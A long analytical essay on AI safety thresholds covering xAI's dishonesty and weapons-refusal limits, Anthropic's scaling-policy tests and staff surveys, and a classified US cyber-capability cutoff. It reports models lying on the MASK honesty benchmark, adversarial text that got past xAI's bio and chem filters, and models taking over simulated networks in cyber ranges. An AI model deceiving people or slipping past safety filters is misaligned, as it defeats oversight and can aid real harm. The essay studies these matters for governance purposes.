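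The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, makes a similar criticism. In its comparison of company policies, it found that xAI hadn't tied its numbers to any threat scenario or to specific safeguards.

The 50% limit is even harder to connect to harm, because nobody has shown that a model becomes difficult to control when it lies on half of the MASK questions. xAI published the limit on the same day as Grok 4's score of 43%, so it presumably knew that its best model would pass.

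### Which models passed

xAI has published or reported MASK results for at least seven models since then.

| Model | Date of model card | Dishonesty rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47%; 63% without reasoning | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49%; 46% without reasoning | MASK |
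| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

Six days after xAI published the limit, the second model, Grok Code Fast 1, exceeded it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's explanation that the score wasn't a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes the model as designed for coding, but the post points out that the limit has no exception for coding models.

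Grok 4 Fast passed in only one of its two modes, according to figures in Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*. The other mode, which skips reasoning, scored 63%. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) presents that mode as a feature for customers who need quick replies, so it was part of the product. The Decoder reported that Grok 4.1 then narrowly passed in both modes.

The later scores are much lower, but xAI had changed the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) suggests that the model became more honest partly because it follows instructions better. For Grok 4.5, xAI stopped counting answers where the model was obviously playing a role. This is reasonable, because a model that plays a liar in a story isn't deceiving anyone. But the Grok 4.5 card gives no score under the old grading, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% came from greater honesty. Grok 4.6's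 rate was nearly three times Grok 4.5's but still far below the old limit of 50%, which would hardly constrain anything on the new test.

Results for the 1-in-20 limit are less complete. The Grok 4 card reports that the model answered almost none of a broad set of harmful requests, but it gives no separate result for the restricted biology and chemistry questions. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that an input filter, which blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model, missed 3% of restricted biology requests and none of the chemistry ones. When testers added text designed to trick the filter, it missed 20% of the biology requests and 12% of the chemistry ones.

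Those last two figures don't prove that Grok 4.1 broke the limit, because the model may refuse requests that get past the filter. xAI also never said whether the 5% applied to people trying to get around the safeguards. This matters because someone who wants a weapon is unlikely to give up after one refusal.

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the model refused 97.9% of dangerous biology questions and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry questions. The shares it didn't refuse, 2.1% and 3.3%, are both under the 5% cutoff, but the card doesn't specify whether these are the questions written with SecureBio. Such a pass can also be unreliable if the test set is small. Grok 4.6 refused all of the biology and chemistry questions.

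### Capping behaviour and measuring ability

Both of xAI's percentages cap the behaviour of a model with its safety training, instructions and filters in place, so a developer can meet them by adding safeguards. Grok 4's model card reports, for example, that adding an instruction to be honest to the system prompt sharply reduced the model's rate of deception.

A trigger based on ability uses tests of what a model can do with its safeguards off, so adding a filter can't lower the score. If the score is high enough, the developer takes on further duties, such as more thorough testing or better protection against theft.

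A model can refuse harmful requests reliably and still have dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 refused almost every harmful request with its safeguards on, but without them it scored 60% on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus laboratories. Human experts averaged 22.1% on the test. Customers would get the model with safeguards, but someone who stole it might be able to remove them. xAI added filters because of Grok 4's biology results, but its framework set no score at which filters were required.

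An ability trigger also treats a well-guarded model and an unguarded one alike. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends pairing each ability threshold with a safeguard threshold. If a model passed the first, its safeguards would have to meet the second. The developer would have to explain why safeguards of that strength keep the remaining risk acceptable, and stop if it couldn't achieve them. xAI's 5% could serve as the safeguard threshold, but xAI never published an ability threshold to go with it.

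### Earlier triggers based on general ability

Companies used ability triggers before xAI set its limits. In 2024, some developers that trailed the leading companies needed a simple way to decide when to start testing for danger. One was Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, whose AGI Readiness Policy is one of the twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Magic chose a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. If its models passed that score, Magic committed to run a full set of tests for dangerous abilities before developing them much further or releasing them.

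METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, turned this idea into a template in its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. It suggested several cutoffs on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and separate cutoffs on tests more closely related to weapons, hacking and AI research. A model could stay in the lenient tier only if it scored below all of them and had no special training on chemical or biological data.

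The template leaves the cutoffs blank but describes them as "conservatively below the state-of-the-art of early 2024". For comparison, it lists GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in May 2024, at 76.6% on the mathematics benchmark MATH and 91.0% on the programming benchmark HumanEval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, got 48.8% on LiveCodeBench problems from that spring, so Magic's cutoff was close to the best performance at the time.

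When a model crosses any line in METR's template, the developer has to start a much more demanding process, which means looking for tasks that a model would need to do to be dangerous and showing that the model can't do them even after a serious attempt at elicitation, including extra training. The developer repeats this at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times as much effective compute. If it can't rule out a dangerous ability, it has to add protections or halt development.

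These cutoffs are based on the reasoning that a model weaker than those already in wide use probably won't create a new danger. That reasoning still holds, but leading models have reached or passed the comparison scores. On BioLP-bench, where a model has to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, GPT-4o scored 20% and the average expert 38.4%. Grok 4 scored 47% in August 2025. On ProtocolQA, a similar test with multiple-choice answers, GPT-4o scored 57.4% and experts 79%, which Grok 4.20 matched in April 2026.

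A newcomer can therefore still use a cutoff below early 2024 performance to decide when to begin testing, but the cutoff can't separate one leading model from another. Its advantage over a fixed number of FLOP is that if better training methods make a small model more capable, its test scores rise, while its training compute doesn't. However, test scores have a maximum. GPT-4o already scores 91% on HumanEval, so even a far better programmer could gain only nine more points.

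### The framework after the SpaceX merger

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026), and xAI now does business as SpaceXAI. Its current framework (xAI, 2026), in effect since 30 June, has no percentages and doesn't mention MASK. The company promises to compare each risk with acceptance criteria that include a safety margin, and to make "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The framework refers to risk tiers but doesn't define them.

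Much of the new vocabulary comes from the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for clear, measurable thresholds, an explanation of why they ensure safety, and a margin for uncertainty, as the Future of Life Institute's comparison shows. xAI's old framework had measurable thresholds but no explanation or margin. The new one has a margin, but the threshold it applies to isn't public.

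xAI hasn't explained the change. One possible reason is legal. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. A regulator could easily show that 71.9% is more than 50%, but would find it much harder to show that an overall judgment was wrong.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) still places the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry below the framework's "safety thresholds", although the public framework doesn't contain any. The model scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three times the expert average. A threshold above that score may be justified, but readers can't judge that without knowing the number. The honesty test is also no longer a strict cutoff, since the Grok 4.5 card calls it "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail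 result".

### Is a bad number better than none?

Defenders of published numbers can point to Grok Code Fast 1. Anyone with the framework and the model's score could see that xAI had released a model over its limit. An outsider could not have checked a promise to keep deception "acceptable" in the same way. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that an explicit risk tolerance lets outsiders see when a company weakens its standards. xAI's removal of its percentages is a clear example.

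Outsiders can check a score only if they can run the test themselves, though. Researchers who get access to the MASK questions can do so, but xAI kept the SecureBio questions internal, so outsiders had to rely on the results it chose to report. The 50% figure also left room for reinterpretation. xAI exempted a coding model, later changed the grading, and finally stopped treating the score as a condition of release.

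The LessWrong post argues that the thresholds were nearly meaningless because meeting them provides little evidence of safety. This seems right about MASK but is less fair to the 5% limit, which at least measures whether people can get dangerous help. xAI would still have needed to test that limit against determined users and connect it to a threat.

Vague limits are common across the industry. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The study measures whether a commitment is present, not its quality, the scoring involves judgment, and the criteria come from much older industries. But a company that copied the best current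 practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, and only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers thresholds.

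## Anthropic's use of tests to rule danger out

xAI wrote its two percentages straight into its policy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead defined danger in words and used numbers to show that a model was still too weak to pose it. The company published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it repeatedly. It reports test results in system cards, the long documents that accompany new models, so outsiders can follow what happened to its numbers as the models improved.

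### From words to numbers

The policy originally sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), tiers with increasingly strict safeguards. A model moved up when it reached a capability threshold. The ASL-3 threshold for weapons, for example, was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

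Nobody can measure significant help directly, so Anthropic added a second layer. It works out how an attacker might proceed, tests the hardest steps, and sets a numeric cutoff for most of the tests. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of test. Any dangerous model should do well on a rule-out test, so a low score shows that a model lacks the ability. A rule-in test is harder, and a high score suggests that the model has the ability. One pair of virology tasks serves both purposes. A score below 50% rules the danger out, a score above 80% suggests it is present, and anything in between calls for more testing.

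Testers often use versions of the model without safety training, and on the automated biology tests they report the best score that any version achieved. One team writes up the results and another criticises them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then weigh all the evidence and choose the tier. No single score decides the tier, so the test thresholds aren't cutoffs in the way that 10^25 FLOP is.

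### The numbers of 2023

Anthropic at first promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. To keep that promise, it needed tests that gave early warning. The 2023 policy therefore called for testing every three months and for a "scaling buffer", so that tests would detect a danger while it was still a sixfold increase in scale away. It also used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours as a benchmark for how independently a model could work.

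These numbers soon proved hard to apply. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported that by October 2024 it had finished one round of tests three days late. It also said that in one area it hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods couldn't predict that far ahead with confidence. It extended the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. A later version of the policy uses ninefold growth a year as an illustrative rate for effective scale, which counts better methods as well as more compute. At that rate, a model's scale would triple in six months and take about ten months to grow sixfold. The longer interval could therefore fit inside the buffer, if the buffer existed.

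### The weapons-planning trial

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first Claude model to get ASL-3 safeguards. Some of the evidence came from a controlled trial of whether the model could help people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a detailed plan. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use versions of Opus 4 or the smaller Sonnet 4 with safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial at only one of seven companies, Anthropic.

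The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Uplift is a group's score divided by the control group's score, and Anthropic reported it as 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Anthropic judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The gap between these thresholds is a guard band, a margin between the working cutoff and the level of real concern.

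Anthropic derived both cutoffs from what it called a "threat analysis", so they are rare examples of cutoffs based on risk. But the system card gives only the results, without stating how much risk Anthropic considered acceptable or how it got from that level to 2.8. Anthropic also wrote that it wasn't sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

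Writing a plan requires no laboratory skill, materials or persistence, so a model can probably help more with writing a plan than with making a weapon. Anthropic used similar cutoffs for the trial anyway, as a precaution.

Since the control group scored 25%, even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4, which is below the upper line. Anthropic listed an alternative, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible, because the largest possible gain was 75. The lower line was possible to reach, but the result was sensitive to the control group's score. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have given an uplift of 2.86, which is over the lower line.

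### Why Opus 4 moved up a tier

Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, below the line of 2.8, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic still judged the uplift too close to the line to rule the danger out, and its other tests gave mixed results. With five attempts at each of the two virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 83% on one, above the rule-in line, and 72% on the other. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of the line of 27 and one fewer than an older model. Deloitte's experts found that it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

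Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the policy required the stricter safeguards if a model had reached the threshold, or if Anthropic hadn't yet determined that it was sufficiently far below. To avoid them, the company had to show that the danger was absent. It couldn't do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic describing this decision as "a precautionary and provisional action", and the company left open the option of removing the safeguards later. Sonnet 4, with its uplift of 1.70, stayed in the lower tier.

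Anthropic also had reason to be cautious because unnecessary safeguards would do much less harm than a lack of necessary ones, which might help somebody start a pandemic. It had already built the safeguards, which included filters for a narrow class of weapons-related requests and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. The filters needed moderately more computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions.

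### The AI research tests stop ruling things out

The policy had a separate threshold for AI research, called AI R&D-4, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. One of the main tests was a set of scaled-down research tasks with a cutoff score of 0.6, which Anthropic described as conservative. A lower score would rule the ability out, and a higher one would require closer scrutiny.

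Opus 4 scored 0.355 in May 2025, less than the older Sonnet 3.7 with 0.440. Anthropic suspected that this was partly because it had tuned the prompts for the older model. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 in November 2025. Results on several other tests rose quickly too:

| Test | Line | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a piece of low-level code | 100× | 73× | 252× | 190×; 427× with experimental tools |
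| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 3.0× | 16.5× | 34× |
| Hard software problems solved | 50% | 40% | 47% | 47% |

Anthropic decided that Opus 4.5 was still below the AI R&D-4 threshold. It argued that the tests consisted of short, well-defined tasks, whereas a junior researcher has to pursue vague goals for weeks and work with colleagues. It also surveyed 18 employees, mostly heavy users of its coding tool. None thought the model could fully automate an entry-level research job, although two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats. Anthropic could rule out the danger only if fewer than half of the participants believed in full automation and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. The median estimate was twofold.

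By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had passed so many of the automated tests that Anthropic planned to discontinue most of them. Its decision about whether the model met the threshold now rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, for which it had set no cutoff in advance. Anthropic asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, but called the case for ruling it out "more tenuous than for any previous model".

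One reason for the doubt is that a low score may reflect poor elicitation, meaning that the testers failed to bring out the model's best performance. In the code-speedup test, Opus 4.6 fell just short of a 200-fold speedup with standard tools but went far past a 300-fold speedup with experimental ones. Anthropic estimates that these speedups take a human expert about eight hours and 40 hours, respectively. Poor elicitation weakens any rule-out test, because such a test relies on low scores to rule danger out.

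### What the staff survey could show

METR examined Anthropic's argument with access to some unpublished evidence. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 45% and at 1% would have given the same answer. With the 19-to-1 weighting of errors in the earlier worked example, the line between the tiers was at 5%, and this survey couldn't show whether participants' estimates were above or below it.

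METR also criticised how Anthropic conducted the survey. Employees could see from the survey's title and opening that their answers would help decide the tier, and Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. Both practices could bias the results towards lower risk, although METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured anyone. One of the five never directly answered whether the model met the threshold, even after the follow-up, so METR considered it inaccurate to report that no participant thought it did.

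METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports of such automation after months of public use. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

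### The biology lines

Anthropic faced a similar problem at the next biology threshold, the ability to substantially help a moderately well-funded state weapons programme. In a trial for Opus 4.5, experts with doctorates wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic set the warning lines beforehand at an uplift above 2 and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, out of 18, in the group with access to the model.

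The Opus 4.5 group had an uplift of 1.97 and averaged 5.8 failures. Its mean score was 66.8%, and one more percentage point would have brought the uplift to 2.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the failure threshold from 4.5 to 1.8, which makes it harder for a model to trigger the warning. It said the new value better reflected the obstacles people face in turning a complex protocol into laboratory work. Its description of the trial no longer included the uplift threshold. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 failures, so the model would have stayed above the old failure threshold too.

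The reason for the change is plausible, because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. But Anthropic had already made that point in the Opus 4.5 system card, about the old cutoff. The trials also differed in length, which makes small differences between the models hard to interpret. Participants had two days with Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6.

Automated biology tests had become much less useful by then. Opus 4.6 passed the lower cutoff on all six tasks in computational biology, while Opus 4.5 had passed it on three. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on trials with people and on expert red-teamers. In one trial, 20 molecular biologists wrote plans for novel biological work, and those with a model scored about twice as high as those without. Anthropic had decided beforehand that the result would be worrying only if some participants also succeeded fully.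 The graders didn't broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to work.

### Version 3 of the policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, the month it released Opus 4.6. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks below acceptable levels. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide standards on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

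The rewrite also gave up on fixing tests in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, states that the company can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its industry-wide recommendations replace the safety levels with a requirement for strong arguments that the risk is low. Anthropic publishes its own reasoning in risk reports every three to six months. Outside review is required only when a report both covers models above the AI research threshold and leaves out important information, although the trust that helps govern the company can also request a review.

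Anthropic still defines its thresholds mostly in words. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic considers whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. Footnotes give rough figures, such as "hundreds" of specialists and a team with millions of dollars, but no test score.

The policy does set numeric thresholds for AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A doubling of the rate of AI progress also meets the threshold if automated research is a plausible cause. For example, if effective scale normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

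The doubling condition addresses one of METR's objections, that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing every researcher. But replacing the whole research staff is a much higher threshold than replacing one beginner, and Anthropic doesn't explain why the danger starts at a doubling rather than at a 50% increase. Anthropic also has to judge what the rate would have been without AI's help, which outsiders would find harder to check than a score on a set of tasks.

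Anthropic also compares new models with old ones. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) concludes that the model doesn't advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating a full analysis, but it makes the safety conclusion for each new model depend on the analysis of an earlier one.

### Did Anthropic replace the lines because they began to bind?

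Anthropic's defence is that when a model passes a rule-out test, it means only that the test can no longer exclude the danger, not that the model is dangerous. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post on his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company couldn't use its rule-out methods and "went forward anyway based on a survey of Anthropic employees". He agrees that the release was acceptable and thinks other companies' systems are worse, but he considers Anthropic's decision-making system broken.

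The defence is logically sound, but it is weaker when few harmless models pass the test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and that every dangerous model would pass but only 10% of harmless ones would. A model that passes then has about a 34% chance of being dangerous. If 90% of harmless models would pass, that chance is only about 5.5%, barely higher than before the test. Anthropic's defence fits the second case. It is less convincing for the 0.6 line in late 2025, because none of the three models in the May 2025 system card had scored above 0.44. The first time a model crosses a line like that, the result should count as a warning.

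Anthropic had promised only closer scrutiny above 0.6, so it didn't break a rule by keeping Opus 4.5 in the lower tier. But it treated uncertainty differently than it had with Opus 4. In May 2025, a result slightly below a cutoff was one reason Anthropic put Opus 4 in the stricter tier. Six months later, it responded to a result slightly above a cutoff with a survey, and kept Opus 4.5 in the lower tier.

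The practical difference was smaller than the labels suggest. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written argument that the model wouldn't cause unacceptable harm by pursuing goals of its own. Opus 4.5 got only a preliminary audit on that point, but Anthropic promised full reports for all clearly more capable models and published one for Opus 4.6. By then Anthropic was doing much of what the higher tier required without saying that the model belonged in it.

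The charge is strongest for the automated AI research tests, which Anthropic stopped relying on after models passed them, and weaker for the cutoffs it changed before any model had crossed them. Opus 4.6 was on the safe side of both the old and the new cutoffs for virology failures. It would probably have met the old survey standard too, since even the original five worrying answers came from 31% of participants and the median productivity boost was again twofold. The survey question had changed, though, so the comparison isn't exact. Anthropic could have avoided much of the suspicion by deciding, before a model reached 0.6, what evidence would replace the test and how strong it would have to be.

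### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind uses a similar two-layer design. Its Frontier Safety Framework describes "critical capability levels" in words, and the company sets the alert thresholds of its early-warning tests below those levels to leave time to respond. The first version, published in May 2024, aimed to retest models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, intervals much like those in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

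OpenAI rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a High ability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open up unprecedented new routes. High models need safeguards before release, while Critical ones also need them during development. A model can reach Critical in AI research by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's current policy uses a twofold acceleration rather than a fivefold one, though the two companies start from different baselines.

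## A classified cutoff for cyber capability

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish the danger levels in their policies, though the test results behind them can be hard to check. In June 2026, the US government ordered a cutoff that is also based on tests of ability, in this case hacking, but it made both the test and the cutoff secret.

### What the order sets up

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The War Department was to work through the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through the head of CISA, its cybersecurity agency. The three secretaries also had to determine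 the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no number and doesn't define advanced cyber capabilities.

The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The wording doesn't make clear whether the director chooses the cutoff or decides whether a particular model is above it. Wilson Sonsini reads it as deciding about particular models, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) attributes both powers to the director. The difference may not matter much in practice, because an official who applies a secret cutoff has a lot of discretion either way.

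The cabinet members also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can then give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer can also help choose these partners, which may get the model well before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of government access. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine writes that Trump declined to sign that version less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned about stifling innovation, and that the length of access was the only substantive change.

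The order also bars the use of this part to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a legal commentary site, argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created one anyway without a statute authorizing it. On paper, the developer of a model that passes the cutoff receives a request, whereas a developer whose model passed the 10^26 line in Executive Order 14110 had a duty to report.

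### How voluntary the tier is

Developers can refuse the request but not the classification, as Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, pointed out in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). Wilson Sonsini says a covered model would be a strong candidate for export controls, which is one way the classification could hurt a developer.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed public access until the company had strengthened their security. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then released it broadly in July with the administration's approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the programme is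 voluntary in name only. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* adds that the action against Anthropic wasn't based on formal tests or agreed thresholds. Both events came before the deadline for setting the cutoff, so they show how much pressure the government can apply but not where the cutoff is.

The duties a cutoff triggers affect where it should be, because light duties justify a lower cutoff than heavy ones. Lending the government a model for a month is a small burden on a developer, while a ban on selling the model would be a large one. The public doesn't know which of these consequences the NSA had in mind.

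### What has become public since August

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been ready on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official's statement didn't mention the test or the cutoff, so it is unclear whether they were ready too. The order classifies the test but not the framework, but the White House has still withheld the framework.

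On 4 August, officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to work largely from memory.

Some of the contents leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". In September, a source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean" (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). It isn't clear how this definition fits with the classified cutoff. A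 model might have to meet both, or the NSA might use the cutoff to decide what counts as a national security risk.

The framework also leaves out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. This exclusion isn't based on hacking ability, so two models with identical test results would be in different tiers if one developer published its weights, even though users could strip that model's safeguards and nobody could recall it. The reason may be industrial policy. On the day of the August meeting, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that the administration wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

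Later in August, the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all the models". But Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that the remarks didn't establish that the programme was fully operating or that any company had provided a model through it. Google had given the government early access to a model in July, before the framework existed, so such sharing doesn't prove that the new process is running. Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked the administration in October about industry's influence on the framework. A week later, the framework was still unpublished, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders couldn't establish.

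The public therefore doesn't know what tasks the test contains, how the NSA scores them or where the cutoff is. The government also hasn't disclosed whether any model is officially covered.

### What secrecy protects

A secret test has two advantages. Developers can't train a model for tasks they have never seen, whether to raise its score or to lower it. A realistic hacking test may contain weaknesses that real networks share, and publishing it could help attackers find them.

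Both are good reasons to hide the tasks but weaker reasons to hide the cutoff. xAI kept its biology questions private and still published its limit of 1 in 20. The NSA could announce that a model is covered if it succeeds in, say, half of its attempts at a secret exercise. Attackers would learn very little from that. A developer might try to stay below 50%, but it would have to guess its score on a test it couldn't run. Neither reason applies to most of the framework, which deals with things like confidentiality and who gets early access. Forlini couldn't establish whether the White House withheld the framework for national security, to avoid outside comment or for some other reason.

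### What developers and the public lose

The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that, unlike with a compute cutoff, developers may not know in advance whether this one applies to their models. The criteria also won't go through the public comment process that is usual for federal standards.

Being able to ask the government in advance helps, but Wilson Sonsini points out that the order sets no deadline for an answer and that the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate". Because there is no published standard and the record is classified, a developer also has little basis for challenging the result. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a developer can see the numeric cutoff and submit evidence that its model doesn't belong in the stricter tier.

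Large companies also learn more by asking whether their models are covered. Suppose a company learns that a model scoring 40% on its own hacking test isn't covered and that one scoring 60% is. It can then guess that the cutoff corresponds to a score in between, and each further model narrows the range. A start-up with a single model learns much less. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) makes the related complaint that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right wants the framework published.

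The public can't judge whether the cutoff is justified. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien) collects comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that broadly welcomed the order. Rosen observes that the order doesn't specify which factors will determine coverage. Rosen's colleague Theo Bearman points out that the process has no apparent role for independent evaluators, and that testing only for hacking would miss models that are dangerous in other areas, such as biology.

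O'Brien wants the NSA to consider models that companies never plan to release, because companies often use their most capable models internally long before releasing them. The framework seems to take the opposite approach. In August, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that if the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, no outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Their assessment would provide a technical check without revealing the test, though the public would still have to trust the assessors. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to create a civilian-led system,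 goes further, arguing that oversight of AI "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026).

The public also has less evidence to compare the cutoff with. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests leading models, but officials told it to pause its public reports while agencies carry out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

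Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the government could widen or narrow its review without telling anyone. Being able to move the cutoff quickly is useful, but it doesn't require secrecy, since officials could also revise the public cutoff in Executive Order 14110. Outsiders noticed when xAI dropped its percentages, but they probably wouldn't notice if the NSA doubled its cutoff because it had too many models to test.

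### How quickly a cyber cutoff ages

Results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that a hacking test can go out of date within months, though Cairncross exaggerated when he argued that conventional AI rules would be obsolete within 48 hours.

AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small company network. It takes 32 steps to complete, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. A newer version did better in May and also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. Both networks were undefended, and AISI gave the models initial access to them.

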